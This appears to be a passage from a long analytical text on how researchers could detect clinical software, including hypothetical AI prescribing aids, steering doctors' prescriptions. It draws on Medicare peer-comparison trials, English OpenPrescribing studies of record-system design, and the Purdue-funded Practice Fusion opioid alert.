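Prescribing records also allow comparisons with peers. Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues (2016), in *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect*, describe how Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people, searched for overprescribers of opioids and other drugs with a high risk of abuse. It compared doctors and other prescribers with peers in the same state and specialty, and flagged those who exceeded roughly the 99.7th percentile in at least two of the three years from 2011 to 2013.

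The search found 1,525 prescribers, who on average wrote five times as many prescriptions as their peers. Authorities had already investigated 21% of them for fraud or abuse, which suggests that the method found people worth investigating. It made only simple adjustments for differences between patients, but more careful ones may not have mattered much with a gap this large.

In September 2014, Medicare sent letters to a randomly chosen half of the group, telling them how far their prescribing exceeded that of their peers. Sacarny and colleagues found no effect on prescribing over the next 90 days and could rule out a reduction of more than 1.4%. The letters did not threaten any penalty, and some may never have reached the prescriber.

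A second trial had more success. In 2015, Medicare identified the 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed the most quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often give to people with dementia despite its risks. Half received three letters saying that their prescribing was high and under review, and the other half received letters about an unrelated regulation.

*Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes* (Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) followed these doctors' patients with dementia until the end of 2018. The letters reduced quetiapine use by 6.7% in nursing homes and by 14.8% among patients living elsewhere. The researchers found no sign that doctors switched to other antipsychotics or that patients' health suffered. The repeated letters and the mention of a review may explain why this trial had a better result than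 the first, but the drug and the doctors also differed.

Other trials of peer comparison have also had mixed results. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reviewed seven, including trials on controlled substances and antipsychotics, and four of the seven changed prescribing.

More recently, a hospital system gave 386 of its 2,034 eligible opioid prescribers a scorecard comparing them with their colleagues. *Design and Implementation of an Opioid Scorecard for Hospital System–Wide Peer Comparison* reports that in each of the five largest specialties, at least 10% of prescribers were outliers on at least one measure. Opioid prescriptions fell by 1.6% a quarter, but the study was observational, so the scorecards may not have been the cause.

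### Why a shared tool produces no outliers

The 1,525 prescribers Medicare selected were 0.2% of those who prescribed these drugs in 2012 and wrote about 10% of the prescriptions. Prescribers whom the comparison treated as normal wrote the other 90%. Sacarny and colleagues mention biased marketing as one possible cause of overprescribing, but marketing that influenced a whole specialty would also have raised the average with which Medicare compared each doctor. A percentile threshold is especially bad at detecting such a change, because it flags about three prescribers in every thousand however much the whole group prescribes.

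Suppose that 100,000 prescribers give drug A to a third of their suitable patients on average, and that their shares are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, or about 63%. The table shows how many prescribers exceed this limit if an AI aid shifts every prescriber's share by the same amount.

| Shift for every prescriber (points) | Above the original limit | Above a limit recalculated from current peers |
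|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 135 | 135 |
| 0.25 | 146 | 135 |
| 2 | 256 | 135 |
| 5 | 621 | 135 |

A shift of 0.25 points, the cautious estimate from the advertising test, adds about 11 outliers, and the number could easily differ by that much through chance in another group of 100,000 prescribers. If the analyst recalculates the limit from current data, the limit rises with everyone's share, so the same 135 prescribers remain above it however large the shift is. Linda Reynolds could see that too many of Shipman's patients were dying because her own practice did not have the same excess.

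Keeping the original limit preserves some information, as the table shows, but counting outliers uses it inefficiently. The average share among 100,000 prescribers has a standard error of only about 0.03 points, so a rise of 0.25 points would be easy to detect. A new guideline or a price cut could also cause such a rise.

Some limits come from clinical standards, not from comparisons with other doctors. The opioid scorecard, for example, tracked prescriptions for more than five days' supply. If an AI aid led many doctors to exceed such a limit, the count would rise even if they all changed together. But no clinical standard sets the share of patients who should receive drug A when drugs B and C are equally suitable.

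Comparing each doctor with their own past, which Spiegelhalter and colleagues also describe for hospitals, would not cancel out a shift that doctors share, but the shift is far too small to see in one doctor's records. For a doctor with 150 suitable patients a year, 0.25 percentage points is about one extra prescription for drug A every two or three years. The CUSUM chart that would have caught Shipman rises only when z is above 1, and this shift would raise the doctor's average z by less than 0.1. An investigator would have to pool many doctors' records to detect the shift, and would then need another group for comparison.

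### Grouping prescribers by their software

Such a comparison is possible if doctors use different software, with each product rather than each doctor treated as the possible outlier. Suppose half of the 100,000 prescribers use an aid that raises drug A's share by 0.25 points, while the other half use one that does not. The difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of about 0.06 points, so a gap of 0.25 points would be about four standard errors.

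For this to work, the investigator needs to know which product each prescriber uses and when they started using it. Insurance claims do not show this. A hospital's purchasing records might, but they would miss a doctor who consults a chatbot on a personal phone. Some prescribers must also use no aid, or one without the same tilt. Two products with different names may run on the same model or carry the same advertisements, so comparing them could show no difference even if both are steering doctors.

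Confounding also remains a problem, since a hospital chain may choose one product for all its doctors and have its own list of preferred drugs. An analyst could estimate how much such differences usually move drug A's share and draw a funnel plot if there were hundreds of products, but three or four are too few for that estimate.

Software changes can help, because investigators can check whether a doctor's prescribing changes when the software does. Researchers have made such comparisons among English family practices, where they could find out which company supplied each practice's software. The evidence is stronger if practices switch in both directions and the negative controls do not change.

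## English prescribing data and the effect of software design

England is a good place to compare prescribing across software systems because the NHS publishes what every general practice prescribes. Each month the NHS Business Services Authority, which pays pharmacies for the medicines they dispense, releases a file with the number of prescriptions and total cost for each medicine and dose in each practice. The files go back to 2010 and contain nothing about individual doctors, patients or diagnoses. In 2015 a group at the University of Oxford, now the Bennett Institute, launched OpenPrescribing, a free website that turns the files into charts. The group joined the files to a list of the record system in each practice and found that software design was changing prescriptions.

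### A generic drug with several prices

*Ghost branded generics* (MacKenna, 2018) describes how the first clue came from a visit to Wakefield, in northern England, to show doctors and pharmacists how they could save money. One of the website's tools lists drugs for which an area pays more than the cheapest areas do. Wakefield's list included 20 mg tablets of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug that doctors there nearly always prescribed by its generic name. The NHS pays a fixed price for generics, which for these tablets was then 3p each, but Wakefield was paying up to 18p.

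MacKenna's team found that the practice, the pharmacy and the number of tablets did not explain the difference. The Business Services Authority then told the team that some prescriptions named a manufacturer in brackets after the generic name. The pharmacy must supply that manufacturer's version and the NHS pays its price, but the published file lists the drug as an ordinary generic. The team called these products ghost-branded generics and believed that doctors rarely meant to choose them.

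MacKenna next tried to prescribe one in two parts of the country. The record system in Islington, London, replaced it with the true generic, while the system in Devon issued the costlier version. The extra cost was £1,174 in Islington and £22,107 in Devon, although Devon has far more patients. A file supplied on request by NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, allowed a better comparison because it listed the record system of every practice in the country. Most of the extra cost came from practices using SystmOne, made by the company TPP.

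*Suboptimal prescribing behaviour associated with clinical software design features* (MacKenna, Curtis and colleagues, 2020) followed England's standard general practices from May 2013 to May 2019. Of the 7,145 practices in December 2018, 2,684 used SystmOne and 4,090 used its main competitor, EMIS. Ghost-branded generics cost the NHS an extra £1.3 million in 2014 and £9.5 million in 2018. The extra cost rose steadily in SystmOne practices and stayed low in the rest. In 2018 it was spread over 31.8 million prescriptions, at about 30p each, and made up roughly 0.1% of England's spending on primary care prescriptions, too little to notice in the total.

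When a doctor searched for atorvastatin, SystmOne, unlike EMIS, listed the ghost-branded versions beside the true generic. Once someone in a practice had picked a version, SystmOne put it at the top of the list the next time any colleague prescribed the drug, for any patient. This saved time, but one accidental click could influence prescribing across the whole practice for years.

The team published its concerns in December 2018, and TPP contacted them. According to the Bennett Institute's *Ghost Branded Generics* (2019), TPP began changing the prescribing screen on February 14, 2019. Doctors could still name a manufacturer where it matters, as it does for some epilepsy drugs. The Bennett Institute warned that the new screen would not alter old repeat prescriptions, so TPP also gave practices searches to find patients already on a ghost-branded product. MacKenna and colleagues report a rapid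 fall in the extra cost, and by May 2019 it had dropped by more than a quarter in 15 of the roughly 190 local areas.

The problem went unnoticed for more than four years, although the data were public, and TPP then took about two months to correct it. Official guidance on the NHS drug dictionary had mentioned that such products could confuse prescribers. MacKenna and colleagues argue that the problem would have been noticed sooner if the Business Services Authority had published the manufacturer's name, which it already held.

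### Drugs that doctors should prescribe by brand

A few drugs are safer when doctors prescribe them by brand name rather than generically. Ciclosporin and tacrolimus stop the body from rejecting a transplanted organ, and switching between versions of tacrolimus can lead to rejection or poisoning. Diltiazem, a drug for angina and high blood pressure, comes in slow-release versions that may not have the same effect at doses above 60 mg. In *Impact of Electronic Health Record Interface Design on Unsafe Prescribing*, MacKenna, Bacon and colleagues (2020) found that doctors prescribed these drugs generically, against national safety guidance, in 316,119 of 2,575,411 prescriptions in 2018, or 12.3%.

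This time EMIS had the worse record, as the table shows.

| | SystmOne | EMIS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extra cost of ghost-branded generics, as a share of generic spending (99th percentile of practices) | 4% | 0.4% |
| Diltiazem prescriptions against guidance (mean) | 7.0% | 22.7% |
| Ciclosporin and tacrolimus prescriptions against guidance (mean) | 7.8% | 23.2% |

A pharmacist on the team again tried both systems. EMIS put the generic at the top of the list even when the pharmacist searched for a brand. It showed a warning, but among several others in a box that was easy to dismiss. SystmOne returned no results for the generic names unless the user ticked a box marked "non-prescribable", and then it showed only that warning. EMIS changed its system after the team shared a draft of the paper.

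The harm to patients is less certain than the difference between the systems. A pharmacist who receives a generic prescription may still hand over the patient's usual brand, and the published data would not show this. The team also spent only 30 minutes on each system, in one place, and practices can adjust their own settings.

### Why the effect was visible

The list of which software each practice used let the team compare costs between practices using different systems. Without it, they would have known that many areas had unexplained costs and that two screens behaved differently, but they could not have tested whether the two were linked.

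The choice of outcome helped as much, because a doctor has almost no medical reason to prefer an 18p tablet to an identical one at 3p. The researchers could work without diagnoses, since no diagnosis would have justified most prescriptions priced above the fixed rate. For transplant drugs and diltiazem, they could rely on written guidance instead. Because the correct rate was known in advance, they also didn't need to compare doctors with their peers, a method that fails when every doctor uses the same tool.

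The differences were also large, about tenfold for the most affected practices in the first study and threefold in the second. The data were published frequently, with January's figures out in mid-March, so the team could see the cost fall within a few months of TPP's correction. Finally, anyone with access to the two systems could reproduce the cause, because the list looked much the same for every patient.

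### Region and practice type

English practices mostly choose the system that their local health authority recommends, so an apparent difference between systems could be a difference between regions. In October 2025, 92.4% of practices in Greater Manchester used EMIS, according to NHS Greater Manchester (2025). In the Bristol area all of them did, according to BNSSG ICB's *GP Practice Electronic Health Record (EHR) Usage* (2025), so systems can't be compared within that area. Practices in the North East and North Cumbria are more evenly divided, with 46% on EMIS and 54% on SystmOne. Figures from North East and North Cumbria ICB imply that 19 practices there switched between 2022 and 2025, all from EMIS to SystmOne. Whatever prompted them to switch might also have changed their prescribing.

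For the drugs that should be prescribed by brand name, MacKenna and colleagues adjusted for the local area, patients' age and health, deprivation, rural location, and whether the practice had a single doctor or dispensed its own medicines. The odds that a diltiazem prescription broke the guidance were 0.25 times as high with SystmOne as with EMIS before adjustment, and 0.24 times as high after. For ciclosporin and tacrolimus, the ratio went from 0.24 to 0.27. Region accounted for 16.4% of the variation in diltiazem prescribing but explained almost none of the gap between the systems.

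The study of ghost-branded generics reports no such adjustment. Practices that dispense their own medicines can profit from costlier products, and if more of them used SystmOne, that could have produced part of the difference. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the screens differed in the way the costs would suggest, and the costs fell soon after TPP changed its screen. However, the fall can't be confidently attributed to the screen change alone, since practices also received the new searches, a public dashboard and press coverage at about the same time. General carelessness at SystmOne practices also seems an unlikely explanation, because it should have made them do worse on both measures in the table, yet they did better on the drugs where a mistake is dangerous.

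A later study by the same group, *Variation in duration of repeat prescriptions* (MacKenna, Brown and colleagues, 2025), had a less clear result. It examined how often practices issued five common drugs for 28 days rather than 56 or 84. After adjustment, the rate of 28-day prescribing was 11% higher with SystmOne than with EMIS (95% confidence interval 2% to 21%). But both systems suggested 28 days by default, and local authorities had their own policies. The share of 28-day prescriptions ranged from 7.2% to 95.0% between areas. MacKenna and colleagues concede that those policies may explain the apparent software effect. Subtle steering by an AI aid would probably resemble this case more than that of the ghost-branded generics, because the difference would be small and doctors' prescribing would also vary for other reasons.

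### Software that practices adopt at different times

Practices rarely change their record systems, but they have adopted newer tools one by one, so researchers can compare prescribing before and after adoption. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (Ellis, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) examines askmyGP, an online form through which patients contact their practice. The study compared antibiotic prescribing in 176 practices that adopted the form between March 2019 and February 2021 with prescribing in 6,221 that did not.

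Practices adopted the software at different times, so an ordinary difference-in-differences analysis would have compared some later adopters with early adopters that the software was already affecting. Ellis and colleagues avoided this by comparing each year's adopters only with practices that never adopted it. They estimated that askmyGP raised antibiotic prescribing by 4.4%, or 1.7 prescriptions per 1,000 patients a month (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.4). This percentage increase is about six times the 0.7% in the cautious estimate for a steered AI aid.

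Even so, the finding is fragile. If the small difference in trends before adoption continued afterward, the effect is not statistically significant at any point. The comparison practices may have used other online forms, and the pandemic began midway through the study. Higher antibiotic prescribing could also mean that more patients with infections were getting through to a doctor. There is no known correct rate of antibiotic prescribing to compare the results against, as there is for the price of atorvastatin.

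Other researchers cannot easily check the result. The prescribing data are public, but Ellis and colleagues obtained the adoption data through an agreement with the supplier and could not share them because they are commercially sensitive.

Public records of software have improved since then. NHS England now publishes each practice's record system annually, and its monthly statistics on online consultations list the supplier. *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, July 2026* (2026) covers 6,116 practices and 9.5 million submissions, though three suppliers sent incomplete data. Supplier labels can also be wrong. *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, September 2025* (2025) corrected a method that had assigned some practices the wrong supplier and had shown only one supplier for practices with several. Such errors make differences between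 groups harder to detect, as wrong exposure labels did in the earlier calculation.

### What is missing for AI aids

A supplier's name does not show whether a practice has switched on an AI feature, and there appears to be no public list of English practices that use AI for clinical advice. The Oxford group had the same problem with older add-on software that shows doctors prescribing prompts. No national record listed which prompts each practice used, and MacKenna and colleagues tried and failed to get the data privately.

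AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes, illustrate how hard such a list would be to compile. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 598 UK general practitioners (GPs), 40% of whom currently used a scribe. Respondents named 34 products. At most about 40% of users said that their practice or local health board had commissioned the scribe, so purchasing records would miss most users. The share of consultations in which users turned it on ranged from 5% to 100%. Most wanted help with paperwork, but 9% of those who described their use mentioned clinical decisions, such as suggesting diagnoses or checking a treatment plan.

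Scribes may be less common than this suggests. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs in August 2025, only 14% used one. After adjusting for other characteristics, Derksen and colleagues also found that the odds of having tried a scribe were 1.65 times as high among SystmOne users as among EMIS users. An analyst who compared practices with and without scribes could therefore mistake an existing difference between record systems for an effect of AI.

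Monthly prescribing totals can also hide advice that varies by patient. SystmOne's list pushed every atorvastatin prescription in the same direction. If an AI aid favoured drug A for older patients and drug B for younger ones, the two shifts could cancel out in a practice's total, and the published files don't include patients' ages, which analysts would need to separate them. Repeat prescriptions, which make up about two-thirds of prescriptions in English general practice, would hide the effect further. If an aid raised drug A's share of new prescriptions by two percentage points, the drug's share of all prescriptions would at first rise by only about 0.7 points. That share would then rise gradually as new patients became repeat patients, without the sudden step that analysts look for.

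The analyst may also not know when to look for a step in the data. The Oxford group could mark February 2019 on a chart because TPP had announced its change. But a developer can update an AI model without telling anyone, and monthly data cannot show which of several updates mattered. Alamoudi (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, calls for version control and audit logs in systems that sort patients by urgency, partly because the systems' performance may degrade over time.

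The English data would be well suited to detecting steering towards brand-name drugs. In the Japanese tests of drug recommendations, AI models tended to recommend brand-name products, which have their own codes in the published English files. If a widely used aid led doctors to write "Lipitor" instead of "atorvastatin", OpenPrescribing could show the rise within months, and few doctors would have a medical reason for the switch.

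### Research on AI tools in English practices

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have linked the English prescribing data to a record of which practices use AI. The Bennett Institute's *OpenPrescribing Spring 2026 Newsletter* (2026) announces a rebuilt website and new measures for morphine, paracetamol and antibiotics, but none that compares practices by AI tool. Alamoudi cites a review of 22 studies of AI triage, none of which used real patient data from routine general practice. A study registered with ISRCTN as *AI triage in general practice* will compare English practices before and after they introduce AI triage, but its main outcome is how quickly staff deal with urgent requests, not what doctors prescribe.

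The closest work with open data concerns online consultations in general. *Clinical outcomes by OC adoption*, an independent analysis of about 6,100 practices, found that 45.1% of patients with type 2 diabetes met all three treatment targets in the practices that used online consultations most, compared with 46.2% in those that used them least. The analysis compares practices at one point in time, so it cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of the kind of practice that relies on it. A companion page, *Online Consultations in English General Practice*, reports that one supplier, Accurx, serves about 49% of practices. An AI product with that share would leave many practices for comparison.

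Records of individual visits allow a finer comparison. The US study *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* compared visits that involved an AI scribe with visits in the same period that did not. Clinicians recorded a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a mental health referral in 14% of visits with a scribe and 17% of visits without one. The rate of antidepressant prescriptions alone did not differ significantly.

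England's practice totals might be too coarse to detect a small shift, even with a perfect list of AI users. Suppose drug A's share varies between practices with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and an AI aid divides practices into groups of 2,684 and 4,090, as SystmOne and EMIS did. The difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of about 0.25 points. An investigator would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.7 points, but would usually miss one of 0.25 points, the cautious estimate. With only 176 adopters, as in the askmyGP study, the gap detectable with the same probability grows to about 2.1 points. As with individual doctors, comparing each practice with its own past would help if the list also gave start dates.

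## Practice Fusion's paid opioid alert

The English record systems changed prescriptions by accident, but in the United States a drug maker paid for a change. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors its electronic health record for free and earned money from drug companies. In early 2016, 6.5% of US physicians used it, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *EHR systems are delivering results for pharma clinical outreach* (2016). From July 2016 to spring 2019, the software showed doctors an alert about pain that Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, had paid for and helped design. The alert followed simple rules and involved no AI, but it was a clear case of steering because Purdue paid for it to raise sales and doctors did not know this. Researchers have since looked for its effect in Medicare records.

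### How the alert worked

Purdue sold three extended-release opioids, which enter the bloodstream slowly and so act for longer. Medicare classes such drugs as long-acting opioids. In 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), Purdue was concerned that doctors were prescribing lower doses as the public became more aware of the dangers of opioids. Practice Fusion offered an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and at patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for Purdue. Practice Fusion's staff estimated that Purdue would gain 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue. Purdue paid $959,700 under a contract that took effect in March 2016. Practice Fusion later admitted these facts in a deal to avoid prosecution.

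The alert went live on July 6, 2016. It first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. If a patient had repeatedly scored 4 or more, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain and then a treatment plan. For the plan, the doctor could choose from an alphabetical menu that included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)".

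The menu named no brand, and doctors could pick any option or none. But it presented extended-release opioids as equal to much safer treatments, even for patients with moderate pain or no previous opioid use. In a March 2016 guideline, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recommended other treatments over opioids for chronic pain and advised doctors to start with an immediate-release opioid if a patient did need one. Staff at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert and left its recommendations out.

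The two companies could measure the alert's results almost immediately. In the criminal charges, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) quotes a Purdue document from October 2016 with a proposal to compare a "test group" of clinicians with a "control group". In December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that the alert had appeared during 21 million visits to 97,000 clinicians, and that prescriptions had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion had a reason to exaggerate, but unlike any outsider, it had a record of who had seen the alert.

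The companies published a more reassuring figure in a poster at a public symposium, which reported that the share of treatment plans mentioning opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. The poster left out actual prescriptions. The alert had prompted doctors to write thousands more treatment plans a month, so the share could have fallen even if doctors were prescribing more opioids. During the design work, a Purdue physician had listed as one concern that the programme "can not look as if we are causing a change in Rx" (prescriptions).

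A Purdue lawyer who attended the December meeting considered pausing the programme, but it continued. By spring 2019, the alert had appeared more than 230 million times.

### From a malpractice suit to a settlement

Investigators found the alert through a series of cases that began with a death unrelated to opioids. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days reports that Annette Monachelli, a 47-year-old innkeeper, died of a brain haemorrhage in 2013 after months of headaches. Her husband sued her doctor in 2014 for failing to order a brain scan. The clinic's electronic record showed that the doctor had ordered one, but nobody had performed the scan.

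The clinic had federal liability protection, so a government lawyer, Owen Foster, defended it. He suspected that the software had failed to pass on the order and began collecting complaints about its developer, eClinicalWorks. The husband settled with the clinic in 2015, before anyone had established whether the software was at fault. Foster's office then investigated eClinicalWorks for fraud, and the company paid $155 million in 2017 without admitting wrongdoing. The investigators used what they learned to look for similar problems at other vendors. Greenway Health settled for $57 million in 2019, and a civil fraud investigation of Practice Fusion uncovered the deal with Purdue.

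According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), Practice Fusion did not voluntarily disclose the scheme and failed to identify it even after prosecutors formally requested documents about Purdue. The company repeatedly told them that it had found nothing troubling. From late 2018, the prosecutors conducted part of their investigation covertly. In spring 2019, they told the company that they were ready to charge it, and it promptly removed every alert that a drug company had paid for.

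On January 27, 2020, the government announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million. About $26 million was for the criminal case over the opioid alert, and $118.6 million settled civil claims, some of which concerned false statements about the software's capabilities. The drug maker appears as "Pharma Co. X" in the government's documents, but *Seven Days* used court records to confirm that it was Purdue.

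The prosecutors acknowledged that they might never have found the scheme without the malpractice suit. No unusual pattern in prescribing data started this chain of cases, although the charges did include such data. They state that clinicians who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, and that the alert led to tens of thousands of extra prescriptions. The difference in rates is weak evidence by itself, because clinicians who treat more patients in pain would both see the alert more often and prescribe more opioids.

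### Matching doctors to their software

A better comparison was possible because of an unrelated government programme. From 2011, Medicare paid doctors to adopt certified electronic records, and the government published which product each doctor reported using, along with the doctor's provider number. Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, matched these numbers to Medicare's yearly totals of each doctor's prescriptions from 2013 to 2021. (CDS stands for clinical decision support, the general name for software that advises clinicians.)

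Li and Zhou's sample contains 57,138 physicians, of whom 5,401 had adopted Practice Fusion before the alert existed. The others used different record systems but worked in the same areas and had the same specialties as the Practice Fusion users. The sample excludes users of four vendors, including Greenway, that had broken other rules of the incentive programme.

They then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' prescribing changed. Each estimate accounts for stable differences between doctors, for anything that affected a whole area in a given year, and for changes in patients' average age, health and other characteristics. The table shows the change among Practice Fusion users relative to the other doctors, with 2013–2015 as the baseline. The figures in brackets are t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error).

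| Outcome | 2016–2018, alert active | 2019–2021, mostly after removal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long-acting opioid claims | +5.9% (3.9) | +11.6% (4.8) |
| Cost of long-acting opioids | +15.4% (4.5) | +30.8% (5.7) |
| Days' supply of long-acting opioids | +11.4% (4.1) | +23.1% (5.2) |
| Short-acting opioid claims | −2.5% (−1.4) | not reported |

The increases in long-acting opioids are all significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level, which requires a t-statistic of about 2, but the change in short-acting opioids is not. This pattern fits the alert's purpose and makes a general change in attitudes to pain a less likely explanation.

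An increase of 5.9% is about 0.8 extra claims a year per doctor, too few for any search for unusual doctors to detect. Across the 5,401 exposed doctors, it adds up to roughly 4,300 claims a year. Li and Zhou estimate the extra cost to Medicare at about $2 million a year while the alert was active and $4 million afterwards. These totals cover only the Medicare patients of doctors in the sample.

The percentages depend partly on the statistical model. The model uses logarithms, which can distort percentage changes when there are many zeros, and more than half of the doctors had no long-acting opioid claims in a typical year. Li and Zhou therefore also ran a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts. Its estimated increases in claims were similar, at 5.1% and 11.0%, but less certain, with t-statistics of 2.3 and 2.7. Its estimated increases in days' supply were roughly half as large,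 at 5.2% and 12.0%.

Exposure in this study means having adopted Practice Fusion, whether or not the doctor saw the alert. Some of the 5,401 doctors may have stopped using the software or rarely treated patients who triggered the alert. Including them would dilute the estimate, so the effect on doctors who regularly saw the alert was probably larger.

### A relative rise during a national decline

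Tracking only the exposed doctors would have shown their opioid prescribing falling, at a time when regulators and the public were pressing all US doctors to prescribe fewer opioids. The table shows the average number of long-acting opioid claims per doctor per year.

| | 2013–2015 | 2016–2018 | 2019–2021 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Other doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

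Between the first two periods, the average fell by 2.5 claims among Practice Fusion users and by 3.6 among the others. The alert's apparent effect is the difference of 1.1 claims, which shrinks to about 0.8 after Li and Zhou's adjustments. The alert seems to have slowed a decline, so a monitoring system that raised an alarm when opioid prescribing increased would not have raised one at any point.

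Comparing the two groups at one point in time would also have misled an analyst. While the alert was active, Practice Fusion users still had slightly fewer long-acting opioid claims than other doctors. They had started from a lower level, so the gap narrowed before it reversed. An analyst needed both the earlier data and the control group to see that something was wrong.

The same could happen with an AI aid that favours a drug whose use is falling for other reasons, as when an old drug faces new competition. The drug's maker would benefit from a slower decline just as it would from growth.

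### Would the two groups have changed alike?

The estimates are correct only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the alert. Li and Zhou could check this over only three earlier years. Taking 2015 as the baseline, they found no significant difference between the groups in 2013 or 2014. A check on so few years can easily miss a modest divergence, so they also calculated how large a later divergence their result could withstand.

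For the three years before the alert, the researchers found the largest year-to-year change in the gap between the groups. They then assumed that, after 2016, the groups would have drifted apart for unrelated reasons by up to some fraction of that change each year. The effect remained significant at the 5% level when the fraction was three-quarters, but only at the 10% level when it was one.

The groups started at different prescribing levels, which is one possible source of drift. The other doctors prescribed more at first, so they would have cut back further even without the alert if the pressure to reduce opioids was strongest on heavy prescribers. Li and Zhou matched the groups by area and specialty but not by earlier opioid prescribing.

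Li and Zhou report that the effect was concentrated among doctors with little experience of long-acting opioids. It was 18.1% for doctors with no claims for these drugs in 2015 and disappeared at around three claims. They attribute this to experienced doctors relying on their own judgement. But a doctor with no claims in one year can only stay at zero or go up, while a doctor with many is likely to come down. The published regression shows no term that measures this tendency among the control doctors and removes it, so the pattern may not be due to the alert.

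Another weakness is that only one vendor was exposed. Doctors at 5,401 separate desks saw the alert, but they all used Practice Fusion's product, so the effect of anything else that changed at the company after 2016 could be mistaken for the alert's effect. For example, Allscripts, another vendor, bought the company in 2018. When Li and Zhou grouped doctors by vendor to calculate the standard errors, the t-statistic for the 5.9% increase rose to 5.6, but such standard errors are often too small when only one group is exposed. The English researchers could try both record systems and see the cause for themselves, though court documents serve much the same purpose in this case.

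### Rival explanations

Li and Zhou tested several other reasons why Practice Fusion users might have prescribed more long-acting opioids. Purdue had long promoted its drugs through sales visits, meals and gifts, and the exposed doctors might have received more of this promotion. In an average year between 2016 and 2018, 4.7% of them received something from Purdue, compared with 4.2% of the other doctors. Accounting for these payments reduced the estimated effect only from 5.9% to 5.5%. By 2019, Purdue was paying only one doctor in the sample, so payments cannot explain the later difference in prescribing.

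State laws are an unlikely explanation too, because the study compares doctors in the same area and year. The estimates were also about as large in states that limited opioid prescriptions or required doctors to check a patient's prescription history.

Li and Zhou also looked at prescriptions of antibiotics and antipsychotics, which the alert did not promote. These should have risen if Practice Fusion users had simply become busier, but they fell by 1.8% to 3.4%, decreases that were not significant at the 5% level. Li and Zhou suggest that long-acting opioids may have crowded out these drugs, which seems implausible for antibiotics because they treat different problems. A simpler possibility is that the exposed doctors were writing slightly fewer prescriptions of every kind, in which case the alert's true effect was somewhat larger than the estimate.

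Patients could also have caused the increase by asking for opioids, especially if they had become addicted. During the alert, the number of Medicare patients who received long-acting opioids from an exposed doctor rose by 2.8% relative to the control group, while the amount per patient did not change significantly. The increase therefore seems to have come from prescribing to more patients, not from prescribing larger amounts to existing ones.

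To include younger patients, Li and Zhou also examined commercial insurance claims for 43 million people. These claims did not identify doctors, so Li and Zhou could only compare areas with more and fewer Practice Fusion users. An area with 1% more users spent 0.15% more on Purdue's products while the alert was active, and the number of claims for chronic pain did not change. This supports the main finding, but areas with many users may differ from others in ways the analysis missed.

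The evidence on harm is even weaker. Areas with 1% more Practice Fusion users had 0.48% more Medicare patients in treatment for opioid addiction in 2020 and 2021. Medicare only began covering opioid treatment programmes in 2020, so nobody can check whether the same areas already had more addiction before the alert.

### Persistence after removal

Practice Fusion removed the alert in spring 2019, but the gap between its users and other doctors did not close. In 2019–2021, its users had 11.6% more long-acting opioid claims than the comparison predicts, almost double the earlier figure. Li and Zhou's yearly estimates rise while the alert is active and then level off.

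This matters for detection because removing a suspected cause is normally a good test of it. The excess of heart attacks at two Boston hospitals disappeared within a month of rofecoxib's withdrawal, and the cost of ghost-branded generics in England fell soon after TPP changed its screen. An investigator who suspected the opioid alert might have waited for a similar drop. With the averages in the earlier table, the comparison would have been:

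(9.5 − 13.7) − (8.7 − 13.9) = −4.2 + 5.2 = 1.0 claim

After the alert was removed, Practice Fusion users wrote roughly one more claim per year relative to other doctors. An investigator using this comparison would have concluded that the alert had no effect, or even that it had reduced prescriptions.

Persistence also makes comparisons between doctors and their own past less reliable. If a steered aid has already shaped a doctor's habits, the years with that aid are a poor baseline for judging the next one. Suppose a hospital replaces a steered AI aid with a neutral one and its doctors keep favouring drug A. An analyst with no data from before the first aid would find no change at the switch and might conclude that neither aid steered doctors.

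Li and Zhou think the alert changed doctors' habits, and they estimate that habit accounted for 54% of the effect even while the alert was active. To get this figure, they measured the chance that a claim was for a long-acting opioid. Relative to other doctors, this chance rose by about 0.012 percentage points in 2016, a further 0.011 in 2017 and a further 0.012 in 2018. They attribute the first increase to the alert itself and the later ones to the habits it had formed.

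However, the alert was active for slightly less than half of 2016, so a full year of it could have had about twice the effect without any change in habits. Doubling 0.012 gives 0.024, close to the total of 0.023 they found for 2017. Habit would then explain only the last step, or about 17% of the effect by their own calculation.

The claims after 2019 are better evidence of persistence, though they do not prove that habit was the cause. Patients who started a long-acting opioid in 2017 may still have been taking it in 2020, since stopping is difficult. Each doctor's number of patients on these drugs would then stay high even if the doctor had gone back to treating new patients as before.

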